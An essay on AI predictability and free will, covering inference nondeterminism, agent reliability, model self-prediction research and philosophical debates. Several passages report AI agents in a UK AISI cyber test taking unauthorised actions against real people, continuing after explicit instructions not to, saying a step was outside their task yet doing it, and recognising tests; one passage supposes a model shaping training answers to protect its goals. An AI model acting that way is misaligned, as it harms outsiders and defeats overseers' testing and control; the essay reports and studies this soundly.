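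A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. It contains billions of numbers called weights. Training sets these numbers, and they normally stay fixed while people use the model. To write a reply, the computer combines the weights with the text so far and calculates a score for every possible next token. It converts the scores into probabilities, picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

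If token i has the score sᵢ, its probability is:

pᵢ = e^(sᵢ/T) / (sum of e^(sⱼ/T) over all tokens j)

T is a setting called the temperature. If there were only three possible tokens, with scores of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities at a temperature of 1 would be about 67%, 24% and 9%. At 0.5, the first token's probability would rise to 87%. At a temperature of 0, the computer takes the token with the highest score.

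Picking a token according to these probabilities is called sampling. The computer usually samples with a random number generator that follows fixed rules from a seed, like the one that repeatedly squares a number. The same weights, input, settings and seed will therefore produce the same reply, as long as the computer does its arithmetic in the same order.

### Eighty answers to one question

The last condition matters more than it seems to. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), the AI company Thinking Machines Lab gave the language model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of 0, which switches off sampling. The model produced 80 different answers, though one would expect them all to be identical, and the most common appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 answers began with the same 102 tokens, up to Feynman's place of birth, where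 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

The differences came from rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives the same result. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and then rounds 1,008 up to 1,010. Real computers keep more digits, but the order of addition still affects the last few. When two tokens have almost equal scores, this can change which one scores higher, and every later token depends on which one the model picks.

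Thinking Machines Lab found that the answer about Feynman varied with how many other people were using the server. A server handles requests from many users in batches, and the size of the batch affects how it divides up long sums, which changes the rounding. Many engineers had blamed the chips, which do many calculations at once and might finish them in an unpredictable order, but the lab found that this was not the cause. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and version of the chips matter too. In models that write out long reasoning before they answer, a small early rounding difference can lead to a different line of reasoning, much as chaos magnifies a small error in a starting number.

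The company rewrote the calculations so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch, and all 1,000 answers were identical. The new calculations were slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 to produce 1,000 replies in a test with a smaller model. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how another group built the method into SGLang, a program for running language models.

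The same set of requests would have produced the same answers again, so the 80 answers were not evidence of the kind of chance that conflicts with determinism. A user couldn't predict which answer she would get because she didn't know what everyone else was asking.

### Agents in a changing world

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it search the web, run programs or send messages. The results return to the model as new input. When an agent books a flight, for example, its next step depends on current prices, which no one can predict from the model's arithmetic, even if that arithmetic is repeatable. Developers therefore usually run an agent many times and measure how often it behaves in a particular way.

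*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) scores how consistently an agent succeeds or fails at a task. If the agent succeeds in a share p of its runs, its score is (2p − 1)². An agent that succeeds half the time scores 0, and one that succeeds 90% of the time scores 0.64. An agent that always fails scores 1, the maximum, because its outcome is predictable. The paper combines this score with other measures, such as how well an agent copes with rephrased instructions, and finds that recent models were much more capable than earlier ones but only slightly more reliable.

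On simpler tasks, some models are already more predictable than people. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) fitted a psychological model with four parameters to choices between gambles. Its predictions had a correlation above 0.75 with people's choices and a nearly perfect one with the choices of language models trained to reason before answering, apparently because those models chose much as an ideally rational gambler would. Ordinary conversational models were harder to predict than these.

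Developers also want to know how a new model will behave before they release it. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes a method in which researchers take the openings of past conversations, have the new model write the next reply, and count how often it misbehaves. This gives them a forecast that they can check after release. Forecasting is hardest when the model uses tools, because a file or database that the earlier model consulted may have changed since.

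Tests can also miss rare behaviour. If a model misbehaves in 1% of conversations, a test of 300 has about a 5% chance of finding no cases, yet a million conversations would contain about 10,000. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate how likely each test question is to produce the unwanted behaviour. The highest of these probabilities rises regularly as they add questions, so they can extrapolate to larger sets of questions. Their forecasts worked for up to about 1,000 times as many questions as they had tested.

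### A replay of a real incident

In July 2026, AI agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations during a cybersecurity test at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body. This happened in 10 of 122 runs of the same challenge across several models, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude Mythos 5 did this in nine of 43 runs. Someone who watched only one of those 43 runs would probably have seen nothing wrong.

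The institute then investigated the most serious run and published a summary, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account. An agent on a long task periodically writes a summary of its progress and continues from that. The researchers recreated the agent's summary from just before the harmful step, edited it and let the model continue. Another program generated the outside world's responses, so nothing reached the internet. This method let the researchers change one thing at a time, although it did not replay the original run exactly.

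Researchers added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. Even with all 16, Mythos 5 went ahead in every run. When they also explicitly told it not to, it still went ahead in three of 25 runs. A forecaster who knew only the original task could have put the chance of some unauthorised action at about one in five. Given the saved summary, she could have been almost certain of the next step. Neuroscientists who record neurons less than a second before a movement are in a similar position, but they can't return the patient to an earlier state and change her memories.

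Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models in 100 similar simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 attempted the final harmful step in 60% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%. The other six models did so in 8% or fewer, and two of them never did.

These rates are hard to apply to real use because some of the models noticed they were being tested. In 89% of its runs, GPT-6 Astra wrote in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated. Anthropic's newer models took harmful actions much less often than Mythos 5, but they also suspected much more often that someone was testing their conduct, so the improvement could come from better behaviour or better detection of tests. A copy of a model reliably predicts the original only if both receive the same input, and a simulation that the model can recognise gives it different input from real use.

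### What does Rice's theorem rule out?

Some writers argue that no amount of testing could make AI predictable. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, cites Rice's theorem, published in 1953. It concerns properties of what a program computes, such as whether it ever prints "yes". If some programs have the property and others don't, the theorem shows that no general procedure can decide, for every program, whether it has that property. The proof for this example takes four steps:

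1. Suppose a checker could tell, for any program, whether it will ever print "yes".
2. Take any program that prints nothing, and add an instruction to print "yes" when it has finished.
3. The new program prints "yes" if the original one stops, and never does otherwise.
4. So the checker could tell whether any such program stops. This would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

The theorem rules out a single method that works for all programs, but people can still prove things about a particular program. For example, an engineer who reads the bank's loan rules and finds that none of them uses letters can be sure, without running the program, that no letter will ever change a decision. Yampolskiy quotes two researchers who take Turing's work to show that nobody can ensure that an algorithm has certain properties without running it, but that isn't true of every algorithm.

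Rice's theorem also depends on programs that may run forever. A language model does a limited amount of arithmetic for each token, and its developers limit the length of the reply, so anyone with a copy can run it to the end and see what it writes. Finding out whether any question would make the model write a certain sentence is much harder. With 100,000 possible tokens and questions of up to 1,000 tokens, there are about 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ questions to try. An external predictor could in principle try them all, but no machine anyone could build would get through more than a tiny fraction. This severe limit comes from a lack of computing power rather than from Rice's theorem.

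An agent that can write programs and store data externally is closer to the unlimited machines in the theorem, but predicting what it will do by Friday still requires only a limited calculation.

### Can a lesser mind predict a greater one?

Yampolskiy also offers his own proof. Suppose a person could accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence, an AI smarter than any human. She could then make the same decisions herself, so she would be as smart as the superintelligence. But by definition no human is that smart, so no human can accurately predict its decisions.

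The weak step in Yampolskiy's proof is the inference that anyone who can predict an agent's decisions must be as smart as the agent. A clerk could correctly predict an AI's decision without understanding it, by giving a second copy of the AI the same input and reading out the answer. Yampolskiy could reply that the clerk and the copy together are as smart as the superintelligence, so no lesser mind has predicted a greater one. This reply saves the proof by limiting it to what people can work out unaided. The proof then has little to do with predictability in principle, which has always allowed the predictor to use a computer.

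The proof also doesn't show that the clerk would usually be wrong without a copy. A beginner at chess can often tell that a grandmaster is about to recapture a queen, even though he can't foresee all her moves. Yampolskiy accepts that statistical predictions can do better than chance, and that his result only limits how good they can be.

Yampolskiy also accepts that people can foresee an outcome without foreseeing the steps. The developers of the chess computer Deep Blue didn't know which moves it would make, but they expected it to try to win. A taxi passenger similarly expects to reach Victoria Station without knowing which streets the driver will take. Yampolskiy also mentions work by Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld, who found that some of Wolfram's automata are computationally irreducible in detail but still predictable in their large-scale patterns.

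Predicting the outcome is less useful when the steps matter most. UK AISI's staff knew what they had asked Mythos 5 to achieve, but not that the model would involve outsiders. Yampolskiy is right to worry about this, but he goes too far when he concludes that unpredictability will make completely safe AI impossible forever. People can sometimes rule out a kind of harm by limiting what a system can do, even if they can't predict what it will try. For example, a chess program that can only send moves to a screen can't take money from a bank account, however well it plays.

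### Can language models predict themselves?

Developers could predict a model's behaviour more easily if they could ask it what it would do. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, tested this by asking models simple questions about their own replies, such as whether the number they gave would be odd or even, or what the second letter of their answer would be. At first the models were about as accurate as always guessing the most common answer. The researchers then trained each model on examples of its own behaviour and tested it on new kinds of prompts.

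After this training, the model Llama 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time. GPT-4o, a generally stronger model trained on the same examples of Llama's behaviour, predicted Llama's behaviour correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour correctly 49.4% of the time, while Llama predicted GPT-4o's correctly 36.6% of the time. When the researchers changed GPT-4o's behaviour by further training, its predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time, although it had seen no questions about the change.

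Binder and colleagues took this as evidence that a model has access to facts about itself that others lack. They suggest that it may work out its reply internally and then report the second letter. That would explain why the models failed to predict features of longer replies, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write. Llama also had no advantage in predicting whether it would change its answer if a user doubted it. It was right 74.5% of the time, while GPT-4o was right about Llama 76.5% of the time.

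Later work has mostly made the case for self-knowledge look weaker. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) points out that a model may predict itself better than it predicts another model just because the two differ. It also tested models' self-knowledge about grammar. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a model's answers about a sentence matched its own probabilities for that sentence no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

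In another test, a model wrote a sentence and then judged whether its own temperature setting was high or low. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) compared its judgements with those of a second model that saw only the instructions and the sentence. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) reports that the first model was no more accurate than the second. For instance, a model asked for a factual sentence generally judged its temperature to be low, a guess anyone could make.

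Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tried a more direct method, in which he altered a model's internal activity and asked whether it noticed. Some Claude models sometimes did. In *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel added a condition in which only the wording of the prompt pushed the model towards a concept. The four models they tested often reported tampering in this condition too, so the models may detect that something is unusual rather than that someone has changed their internal state. Singh and colleagues couldn't test the version of Claude that Lindsey had used. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Lindsey accepts that models predict themselves better than they predict others, but doesn't think this shows awareness of how they work.

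For practical prediction, it matters more whether a model can describe its general tendencies, such as how often it gives in to a user who is wrong. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked 12 versions of various models to predict their behaviour in nine sets of tests. They measured how well each kind of prediction tracked which situations produced more of the behaviour, with 1 for a perfect correlation and 0 for none:

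| Basis of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model's answer about itself, from a general description | 0.04 |
| The model's answer about itself, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model's answer about AI agents in general, after seeing the questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, after seeing the questions | 0.35 |
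| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

The models seem roughly able to predict how AI systems behave, but much less able to predict how they themselves differ. They were also biased in their own favour. When asked about harmful behaviour from a general description, they gave rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. The largest models showed no clear improvement.

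Järviniemi and colleagues found a similar gap between models' answers and their actions in their replays. When they stopped Mythos 5 and asked about the harmful step, it often answered that the step would hurt a real person and was outside its task. When they let it continue from the same point, it took the step anyway. Six of the seven models in this part of the study frequently did the same.

People, too, often give confident but mistaken reasons for what they have done. But in the Dutch study of births, people's own plans were among the most useful information the forecasters had. Researchers have not found comparably useful self-reports from language models.

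Blandfort and Pawar trained four models to know themselves better, using records of the models' own behaviour. The models got better at the predictions they had practised, but the training also changed their behaviour, so their predictions partly described how they had behaved before. An embedded predictor has the same problem whenever making a prediction affects what it predicts.

### Copies and replays

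Binder and colleagues mention that running a model is a much simpler way to find out what it would do. Someone who has the weights, input and random seed, and controls the order of arithmetic, can know a reply before the user sees it. This method is equally effective when nobody understands how the model works.

An AI agent's future actions are harder to predict than a single reply because they depend on inputs from other people and the rest of the world. If the agent emails a customer, its next action is only as predictable as the customer's answer. But Aaronson's definition allows a predictor to receive those inputs as they arrive, and such a predictor can run a copy of the agent to forecast how it will respond.

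Engineers can copy an AI system's state without damaging it, but nobody knows whether the laws of physics allow a machine that could do the same with a brain.

In practice, not every AI system is easier to predict than a person. A customer who has only a chat window can't copy the model's weights, and may find the model harder to predict than a person she knows well. But the company that runs the model can return it to the same state a thousand times, as God does with the universe in van Inwagen's thought experiment about Alice. If the company uses a new random seed each time, the replies will vary, and the share of each kind will settle towards a stable figure. If it keeps the seed and the order of arithmetic the same, all thousand replies will be identical.

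## Do AI systems meet the conditions for free will?

List thinks an AI system may have a choice even if a company restarts it from the same state a thousand times and gets the same reply each time. In his view, a machine has free will if it meets the same conditions as a person, and we should judge whether it does by what we have to assume about it to explain its behavior.

### List's three conditions

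To have free will, an AI system must be an intentional agent, which acts towards goals on the basis of belief-like and desire-like states. It must have alternative possibilities, meaning there is more than one thing it could do. It must also have causal control, meaning its own beliefs, goals and intentions make the difference to what it does.

List illustrates causal control with someone who raises an arm to vote yes in a committee. The intention to vote yes makes the difference if the arm would not have gone up without it, and would still have gone up with it in similar circumstances. The exact state of the voter's neurons explains the movement less well, because the arm would still have gone up if a few neurons had fired differently, as long as the voter still meant to vote yes.

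Dennett held that anything we can usefully predict by attributing beliefs and desires to it is an agent by definition. List wants agency to depend less on the observer, so he treats a successful explanation in those terms as evidence of agency rather than as what makes something an agent.

A thermostat and a simple chess program fail the test. We can explain what the thermostat does more simply by describing its sensor and switch than by saying it "believes" the room is too cold and "wants" it warmer. We can likewise describe the chess program as a fixed rule that turns each position into the next.

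List's verdict on the chess program is less secure. The rule is short only if we state it as "play the move with the highest score", and the score represents what the program is trying to achieve. List acknowledges this possible objection in a footnote. The computer scientist John McCarthy had a less demanding standard. *A Model of Free Will for Artificial Entities* (Sanchis, 2018) describes his "simple deterministic free will" as working out the possible actions and their consequences, then taking the preferred action. A chess program that looks a few moves ahead meets this standard.

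Suppose a user asks an AI agent to book the cheapest flight from Helsinki to Lisbon. The agent searches several airlines, finds that one website is down and tries another. It would probably have booked a different flight if the user had wanted the shortest one, but it would usually have booked the same flight if the server had added up its numbers in a different order. So the choice seems to depend on the goal and not on most details of the arithmetic. To explain why the agent chose this flight, we would also mention the flights it passed over. List thinks explanations of this kind presuppose that the agent had alternatives.

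We could describe the language model inside this agent, too, as a fixed rule that turns text into probabilities for the next token. List answers that such a description may be useless as an explanation when a system is complex enough. Any verdict is therefore provisional, because researchers might one day explain the booking without mentioning goals. List claims only that more and more AI systems seem to be agents and that free will may come in degrees, not that any current system has free will.

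### What the test doesn't require

On List's account, a predictable agent can have free will. An agent that always books the cheapest flight, for example, is easy to predict because it has a goal and pursues it well. Its algorithm can also be deterministic, since List thinks alternatives exist at the level of agency even if the hardware is deterministic.

List also argues that free will does not require consciousness, because observers can establish from the outside whether something has free will, whereas consciousness concerns what it is like to be that thing. A philosophical "zombie", which behaves exactly like a person but experiences nothing, could have free will in List's sense, and a being that had experiences but controlled nothing would be conscious without free will. List accepts that free will and consciousness may occur together in people and other animals.

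Many AI systems act only when someone gives them a task, but the system, rather than the user, might still be the agent. List compares such a system to a hibernating animal, whose agency is temporarily dormant. He also imagines a military drone that watches a coastline for long periods and responds to threats nobody specified in advance. It would be hard to say that a person initiates each of the drone's actions.

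List separates free will from moral responsibility, which also requires an ability to think morally. Great apes probably have free will in his sense but largely lack that ability. An AI system could therefore meet his conditions for free will without being morally responsible for its actions.

### Martela on functional free will

The Finnish philosopher Frank Martela applied List's conditions to two agents in a 2025 article in the journal AI and Ethics. Neuroscience News' *Does AI Have Free Will?* describes both. Voyager is a real agent that uses a language model to play the video game Minecraft. "Spitenik" is a fictional assassin drone with the abilities of today's unmanned aircraft. Martela argues that the only viable way to explain either agent is to suppose that it has goals, faces alternatives and acts on its intentions.

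He concludes that both have "functional free will", which an entity has if we need to attribute free will to it in order to understand and predict its behaviour. He doesn't claim that they are conscious or that they have "physical free will", which would require their intentions to alter physical chains of cause and effect. List rejects the distinction between functional and physical free will. He thinks free will exists only at the level of agency, and that the word "functional" wrongly suggests a lesser version.

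Voyager is the better example, since Spitenik is fictional and does only what its story describes. But even with Voyager, Martela's claim about prediction is too strong. Someone with a copy of the model and the game can predict Voyager's next move by running them, without attributing any goals to it, though she might not understand why Voyager is digging for iron.

### Should a free machine be unpredictable?

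Some researchers connect free will in machines with unpredictability. In a chapter of *Beyond AI* (eds. Romportl, Ircing et al., 2013), Alžběta Krausová and Hananel Hazan define free will as an independent force that can set its own purpose and change its intentions "deliberately and unpredictably". They compare it to a driver who can leave the usual route at any time because she feels like it. They recommend giving an AI system a quantum random number generator so that it could decide in a "completely illogical way" at any time. They argue that without some randomness, a machine can only build new rules on old ones and will never reach an original understanding of anything.

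Sanchis proposes a simpler mechanism, in which an agent has free will if it can make a predictable choice and then immediately replace it with a random one. In his example, the agent drives when it rains, cycles when the sky is grey and walks when the weather is good. On a sunny day it decides to walk, but something triggers a switch, and it picks at random from walking, cycling, driving and staying where it is.

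Randomness can help a program find solutions that its usual methods would miss. But a pseudorandom number generator with a secret seed would normally do this as well as a quantum one, and neither can set a purpose. In Sanchis's model, the agent may not know what triggers its switch away from a habit, so it has no more control over the switch than it had over the habit.

Krausová and Hazan's more promising suggestion draws on neuroscience. They cite Peter Tse's theory that, after a decision, neurons can reset the criteria that determine how they will respond next time. A machine that could do something similar for good reasons would have some control over its future choices, even if someone could predict every change it made.

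### Keshet on commitments

In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) agrees that randomness isn't freedom, but is much more negative than List about language models. Sampling can make a model give different answers to the same question, but Keshet says this involves no choice because the model doesn't commit itself to any of them.

Keshet argues that moral responsibility requires an agent that makes commitments and regards its actions as its own. Someone who promises to help a friend move house knows what she has committed herself to, can tell later whether she kept the promise, and can admit it if she didn't. Keshet thinks this is possible only if her thoughts mean something to her. When she sees a dog in the yard and thinks "there is a dog in the yard", the thought is about the dog whether or not anyone interprets it. A thermometer's reading of 22°C is about the temperature only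 because people interpret it that way. If the reading is wrong, the thermometer is faulty, but it hasn't made a mistake.

Keshet groups language models with the thermometer. A model may write that people ought to keep promises and later, in another conversation, justify breaking them, without regarding either position as binding. He includes models that write out their reasoning before answering, because he thinks they still select text by statistical patterns.

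Keshet is right about sampling, but List's test doesn't rely on it. The flight-booking agent would have the same goal at a temperature of 0. Keshet's description of training as learning to predict the next token of human text, with no sampling until people use the model, is true only of the first stage. Developers now also use reinforcement learning, in which a model samples its own answers and the training strengthens whatever led to the high-scoring ones.

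Keshet also claims that language models fail compatibilist tests because they don't respond to reasons. The bank's old loan program did fail, since no letter could affect its decisions. But a language model that read the applicant's letter might well recommend the loan because he had missed payments while in hospital, and reject it if he had missed them while on holiday. By Fischer and Ravizza's standard, that is at least some responsiveness to reasons. Keshet would reply that the model doesn't recognise the illness as a reason, but he would then have to explain what recognition involves beyond using the information appropriately in many situations. If it involves conscious understanding, he is adding a condition that many compatibilists don't state.

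### Revising one's own goals

*The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence*, a paper from Sharif University of Technology in Tehran, also argues that List's conditions are too weak. It says they capture only "functional autonomy", the ability to pursue a fixed goal flexibly without human help. Strong free will, it argues, also requires the ability to revise one's ultimate goals in light of one's values. According to the paper, this takes consciousness and emotions such as guilt and pride, because nothing matters to a system that feels nothing. It classifies all current AI systems as having only functional autonomy.

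Two of the critique's objections don't apply to List's account. According to the critique, List treats beliefs and goals as convenient summaries with no causal role, but his third condition requires them to make a difference to what the agent does. Another objection is that developers could avoid blame by saying that the system made the decision. List's test wouldn't justify this excuse, because he doesn't infer responsibility from free will.

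The point about goals is stronger. Hakli and Mäkelä's *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* describes a man whose tyrannical father, a soldier, raises him to share his values. He becomes a mercenary, grows uneasy about the killing, rethinks his whole life and ends up as a peace activist. The flight-booking agent may weigh a nine-hour wait against the saving, but it won't reconsider whether to book flights at all.

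Even the mercenary probably didn't revise everything. If he gave up war because it causes needless suffering, he already cared about suffering, or came to care about it because of something else he valued. Farnsworth (2017) argues in *Can a Robot Have Free Will?* that an agent needs a higher goal to choose a goal for a reason, so the highest goal of any agent, including a person, must come from chance, design or natural selection. If strong free will means choosing one's highest goal, nobody has it. A more reasonable requirement is that an agent can revise many of its important goals, which is a matter of degree.

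### Does a free agent have to make itself?

Farnsworth objects to free will in today's robots for a different reason. He thinks a free agent must be a "Kantian whole", a system whose parts depend on the whole for their existence. His standard example is a bacterium, whose own chemistry makes the molecules it consists of. People made and assembled the parts of a Mars rover and programmed its goals, so Farnsworth regards it as an extension of ourselves, like a very sophisticated hammer. The rover and its design team together might qualify as a free agent.

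His other requirements are less demanding. An agent must predict the outcome of each of its options and choose between them according to its own goal. To have what he calls deep free will, it must also choose between goals. He doesn't think consciousness is necessary, and he suspects that fairly simple organisms have free will if they can learn.

Engineers might be able to build a machine that maintains itself. In a paper on consciousness, *Minimal Autopoiesis in an AI System*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel imagines a solar-powered robot that moves towards light when its charge is low. It orders replacements for faulty parts, checks that they are compatible and installs them. Farnsworth could object that people built the first version of the robot and gave it its goals. But a bacterium is also made by something else, its parent cell, and by Farnsworth's own account natural selection gave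 it its goals. Self-making may help to show where an agent ends and its surroundings begin, but it is less clear why it should make the agent's choices freer.

### Manipulation arguments

For decades, philosophers have used thought experiments about manipulated people to discuss whether goals that come from design leave an agent less free than goals that come from natural selection. Incompatibilists originally used these thought experiments to argue against compatibilism.

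Pereboom tells four stories in which Professor Plum kills Ms White for selfish reasons. In the first, neuroscientists created Plum and control his reasoning from moment to moment. In the second, they programmed him to be selfish at the start of his life and then left him alone. In the third, his family and community trained him to be selfish when he was too young to resist. In the fourth, he had a normal upbringing in a deterministic world. In every story, Plum acts on his own desires and can respond to reasons, so he passes the usual compatibilist tests. Pereboom expects us to excuse Plum in the first story and sees no difference between one story and the next that could make him responsible, so he concludes that Plum isn't responsible even in the fourth. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Compatibilism*, Pereboom thinks the best explanation for Plum's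 lack of responsibility is that his actions trace back entirely to conditions beyond his control.

Mele's zygote argument needs only one intervention. A goddess called Diana knows the complete state of a deterministic world and its laws. She creates a zygote (a fertilised egg) in a woman called Mary, knowing that it will grow into a man called Ernie, who will do a particular thing 30 years later. She never interferes again. The argument then runs:

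1. Ernie isn't responsible for what he does.
2. Ernie doesn't differ in any relevant way from someone who began life normally in a deterministic world.
3. So nobody in a deterministic world is responsible for anything.

A compatibilist can reject the first premise and say that Ernie is an ordinary man with an odd origin. Schlosser rejects the second in *Manipulation and the zygote argument*. Mickelson thinks the story's real lesson is about luck. Nobody, including Ernie, creates himself, whether or not the world is deterministic. This point is close to Galen Strawson's regress and supports scepticism about everyone's free will.

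### Does design rule out responsibility?

Hakli and Mäkelä argue that even robots with consciousness, emotions and the ability to reflect on their values wouldn't be responsible, because of how they acquired these capacities. They grant for the sake of argument that engineers will build such robots, since whenever a philosopher names an ability that robots lack, engineers can reply that the next generation will have it.

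Hakli and Mäkelä rely on another of Mele's stories. Ann is a philosopher who happily works twelve hours a day. Her colleague Beth has decided, after years of reflection, that other things matter more. Their dean secretly has Beth brainwashed so that she shares Ann's values. The two women are now alike in every relevant way, but Mele thinks only Ann is autonomous, because Beth is stuck with values that someone else forced on her. Hakli and Mäkelä think robots are like Beth, because even a robot that learns must start with some objective, such as a reward function (a rule that scores its behaviour), and it can't get rid of that objective.

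One could reply that people don't choose their genes or upbringing either. Hakli and Mäkelä accept this, but say that what matters is how an agent acquired its values, and that engineering is more like brainwashing than like growing up. One weakness of this comparison is that the brainwashers destroyed values Beth already had, and a new robot has none. Hakli and Mäkelä answer with Mele's example of a devil who creates an agent with unshakeable values. Those values are forced on the agent even though they replaced nothing.

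This answer seems to rule out responsibility in humans too. Hakli and Mäkelä also say that values can be forced on an agent without anyone doing the forcing. Babies are born with hunger, a dislike of pain and a tendency to grow attached to their caregivers, and they can't get rid of these. If such drives don't stop people from becoming responsible adults, it isn't clear why a starting objective must stop a robot. Responsibility seems to depend on how much the agent can later examine and change. Hakli and Mäkelä doubt that a robot could change as the mercenary did, but they have already granted, for the sake of argument, that it can adopt the values it finds best supported by reasons.

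Developers of language models also have less control over their products than Diana has over Ernie. She knows what he will do 30 years later, while they often learn what a model does by testing it. This difference may affect how much blame the developers deserve, but it doesn't make the model freer. If Diana had created the same zygote by accident, Ernie would have lived the same life and had just as much control over it.

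### Do models have goals of their own?

There is fairly good evidence that language models contain something like beliefs. List cites work by Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, who found individual artificial neurons that reliably encoded where places are and when events happened. A model that represents where Lisbon is has part of what it needs to act on a goal, but this doesn't show that any goal it acts on is its own.

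If a model reasoned, unprompted, that its answers during training would shape its later behaviour, and chose those answers to protect certain goals, it would seem to treat those goals as worth keeping. That would be some evidence against Keshet's view that models take no stance towards what they do. But the model's written reasoning may not be what produces its behaviour. Even if it is, protecting a goal is different from being able to revise it, and the mercenary made his values his own partly by giving up the ones he could no longer defend.

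The UK AI Security Institute's replays give Keshet's view some support. In them, Claude Mythos 5 took a harmful step that it often said, when asked, was outside its task. Its stated judgement apparently didn't commit it to anything. People also act against their better judgement, so one such failure wouldn't show that an agent has no commitments. But someone who did this regularly would struggle to convince others that she meant what she said.

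Overall, the evidence supports the claim that current AI agents pursue goals, but it gives much less support to the claim that they own those goals in the way Keshet or the Sharif critique requires.

### Disagreements about facts and about words

List and Keshet disagree less about responsibility than they seem to, because they use "free will" differently. Keshet uses it for the kind of agency that responsibility requires, while List uses it for something that apes probably have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Incompatibilism* warns about a similar change in usage, in which many writers now use "compatibilism" for a claim about moral responsibility rather than free will. If List and Keshet used different words for the two things, they could agree that current models aren't responsible. They would still disagree about whether models have beliefs and respond to reasons,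 which evidence could help resolve.

Evidence could help with some of the other proposed requirements too:

| Proposed requirement | How could we tell whether an AI system meets it? |
|---|---|
| Goals that explain its behaviour | Change the goal and see whether the behaviour changes |
| Quantum randomness | Inspect the hardware |
| Making and maintaining itself | Find out who builds and repairs it |
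| Revising its important goals | Observe it for a long time, with nobody retraining it |
| Consciousness | There is no agreed test |
| A history without manipulation | The history is known, but people disagree about what counts as manipulation |

The last requirement raises a moral question. Hakli and Mäkelä disagree with their critics about whether a designer's influence excuses an agent when a parent's doesn't, and neither an experiment nor a clearer definition of free will would settle it.

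## Do people regard a predictable agent as free and responsible?

Philosophers on both sides of the free will debate claim that common sense supports them. Kane says most people start out as incompatibilists and that it takes clever philosophers to talk them out of it. Compatibilists such as Susan Wolf say their view fits ordinary judgements about responsibility. Hardly anyone tested these claims until about twenty years ago. Since then, researchers have described perfectly predictable people to many volunteers and asked whether the people described are free.

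### A computer that foresees a bank robbery

*Surveying Freedom* (Nahmias, Morris and colleagues, 2005) presented determinism to students through a story, because many took the word itself to mean something like "the lack of free will". In the story, a supercomputer has complete information about the laws of nature and the current state of everything in the world. In 2150, twenty years before Jeremy Hall is born, it deduces that he will rob a certain bank at 6 pm on 26 January 2195, and he does. Jeremy never hears about the prediction, so he has no chance to defy it.

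Most of the students thought such a computer was impossible, and some gave chaos or quantum theory as the reason. The researchers asked them to suspend disbelief and say whether Jeremy robs the bank of his own free will. Other students read that he saves a child from a burning building or goes jogging, or answered a different question about him:

| What Jeremy does | He acts of his own free will | He deserves blame or praise | He could have chosen not to |
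|---|---|---|---|
| Robs a bank | 76% | 83% | 67% |
| Saves a child | 68% | 88% | 38% |
| Goes jogging | 79% | Not asked | 43% |

Each percentage comes from a separate group of only 14 to 22 students. With 21 people, a result of 76% is compatible with a true figure from about 55% to 89%, so most of the differences in the table mean little. The majorities for free will are more convincing because they appeared for all three actions and in several pilot studies. Most students in one group thought Jeremy saved the child freely, while most in another thought he couldn't have chosen not to. Some people may agree with Frankfurt that an act can be free without alternatives.

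One could object that the students noticed the prediction but overlooked the determinism behind it. Nahmias and colleagues reply that it would still matter if people saw no conflict between free will and such predictability. They also tested a story with no predictor, in which genes and upbringing completely cause the beliefs and values of identical twins. Fred, raised by a selfish family, finds a wallet and keeps the money, while Barney, raised by a kind family, returns it. Of 34 students, 76% said that both men acted of their own free will, although in another group only 60% blamed Fred.

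The researchers excluded students who failed a question about whether the story was deterministic. This was reasonable, but it may have removed some incompatibilists. A student who was sure that Jeremy was free, and that freedom rules out determinism, might have concluded that his world couldn't be deterministic and so failed the question.

### Does anger make people compatibilists?

Nichols and Knobe (2007), in *Moral Responsibility and Determinism*, got very different answers by changing the question. They told students at the University of Utah about Universe A, in which past events completely cause everything that happens, including a man's decision to have French fries for lunch. Given the past, his decision "had to happen". Universe B differs only in that past events do not completely cause human decisions. More than 90% of the students thought our own universe was more like B.

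Some students then read about Bill, who lives in Universe A and burns down his house with his wife and three children inside to be with his secretary. Of these students, 72% said Bill is fully morally responsible. Other students were asked whether anyone in Universe A can be fully morally responsible for their actions, and 86% said no.

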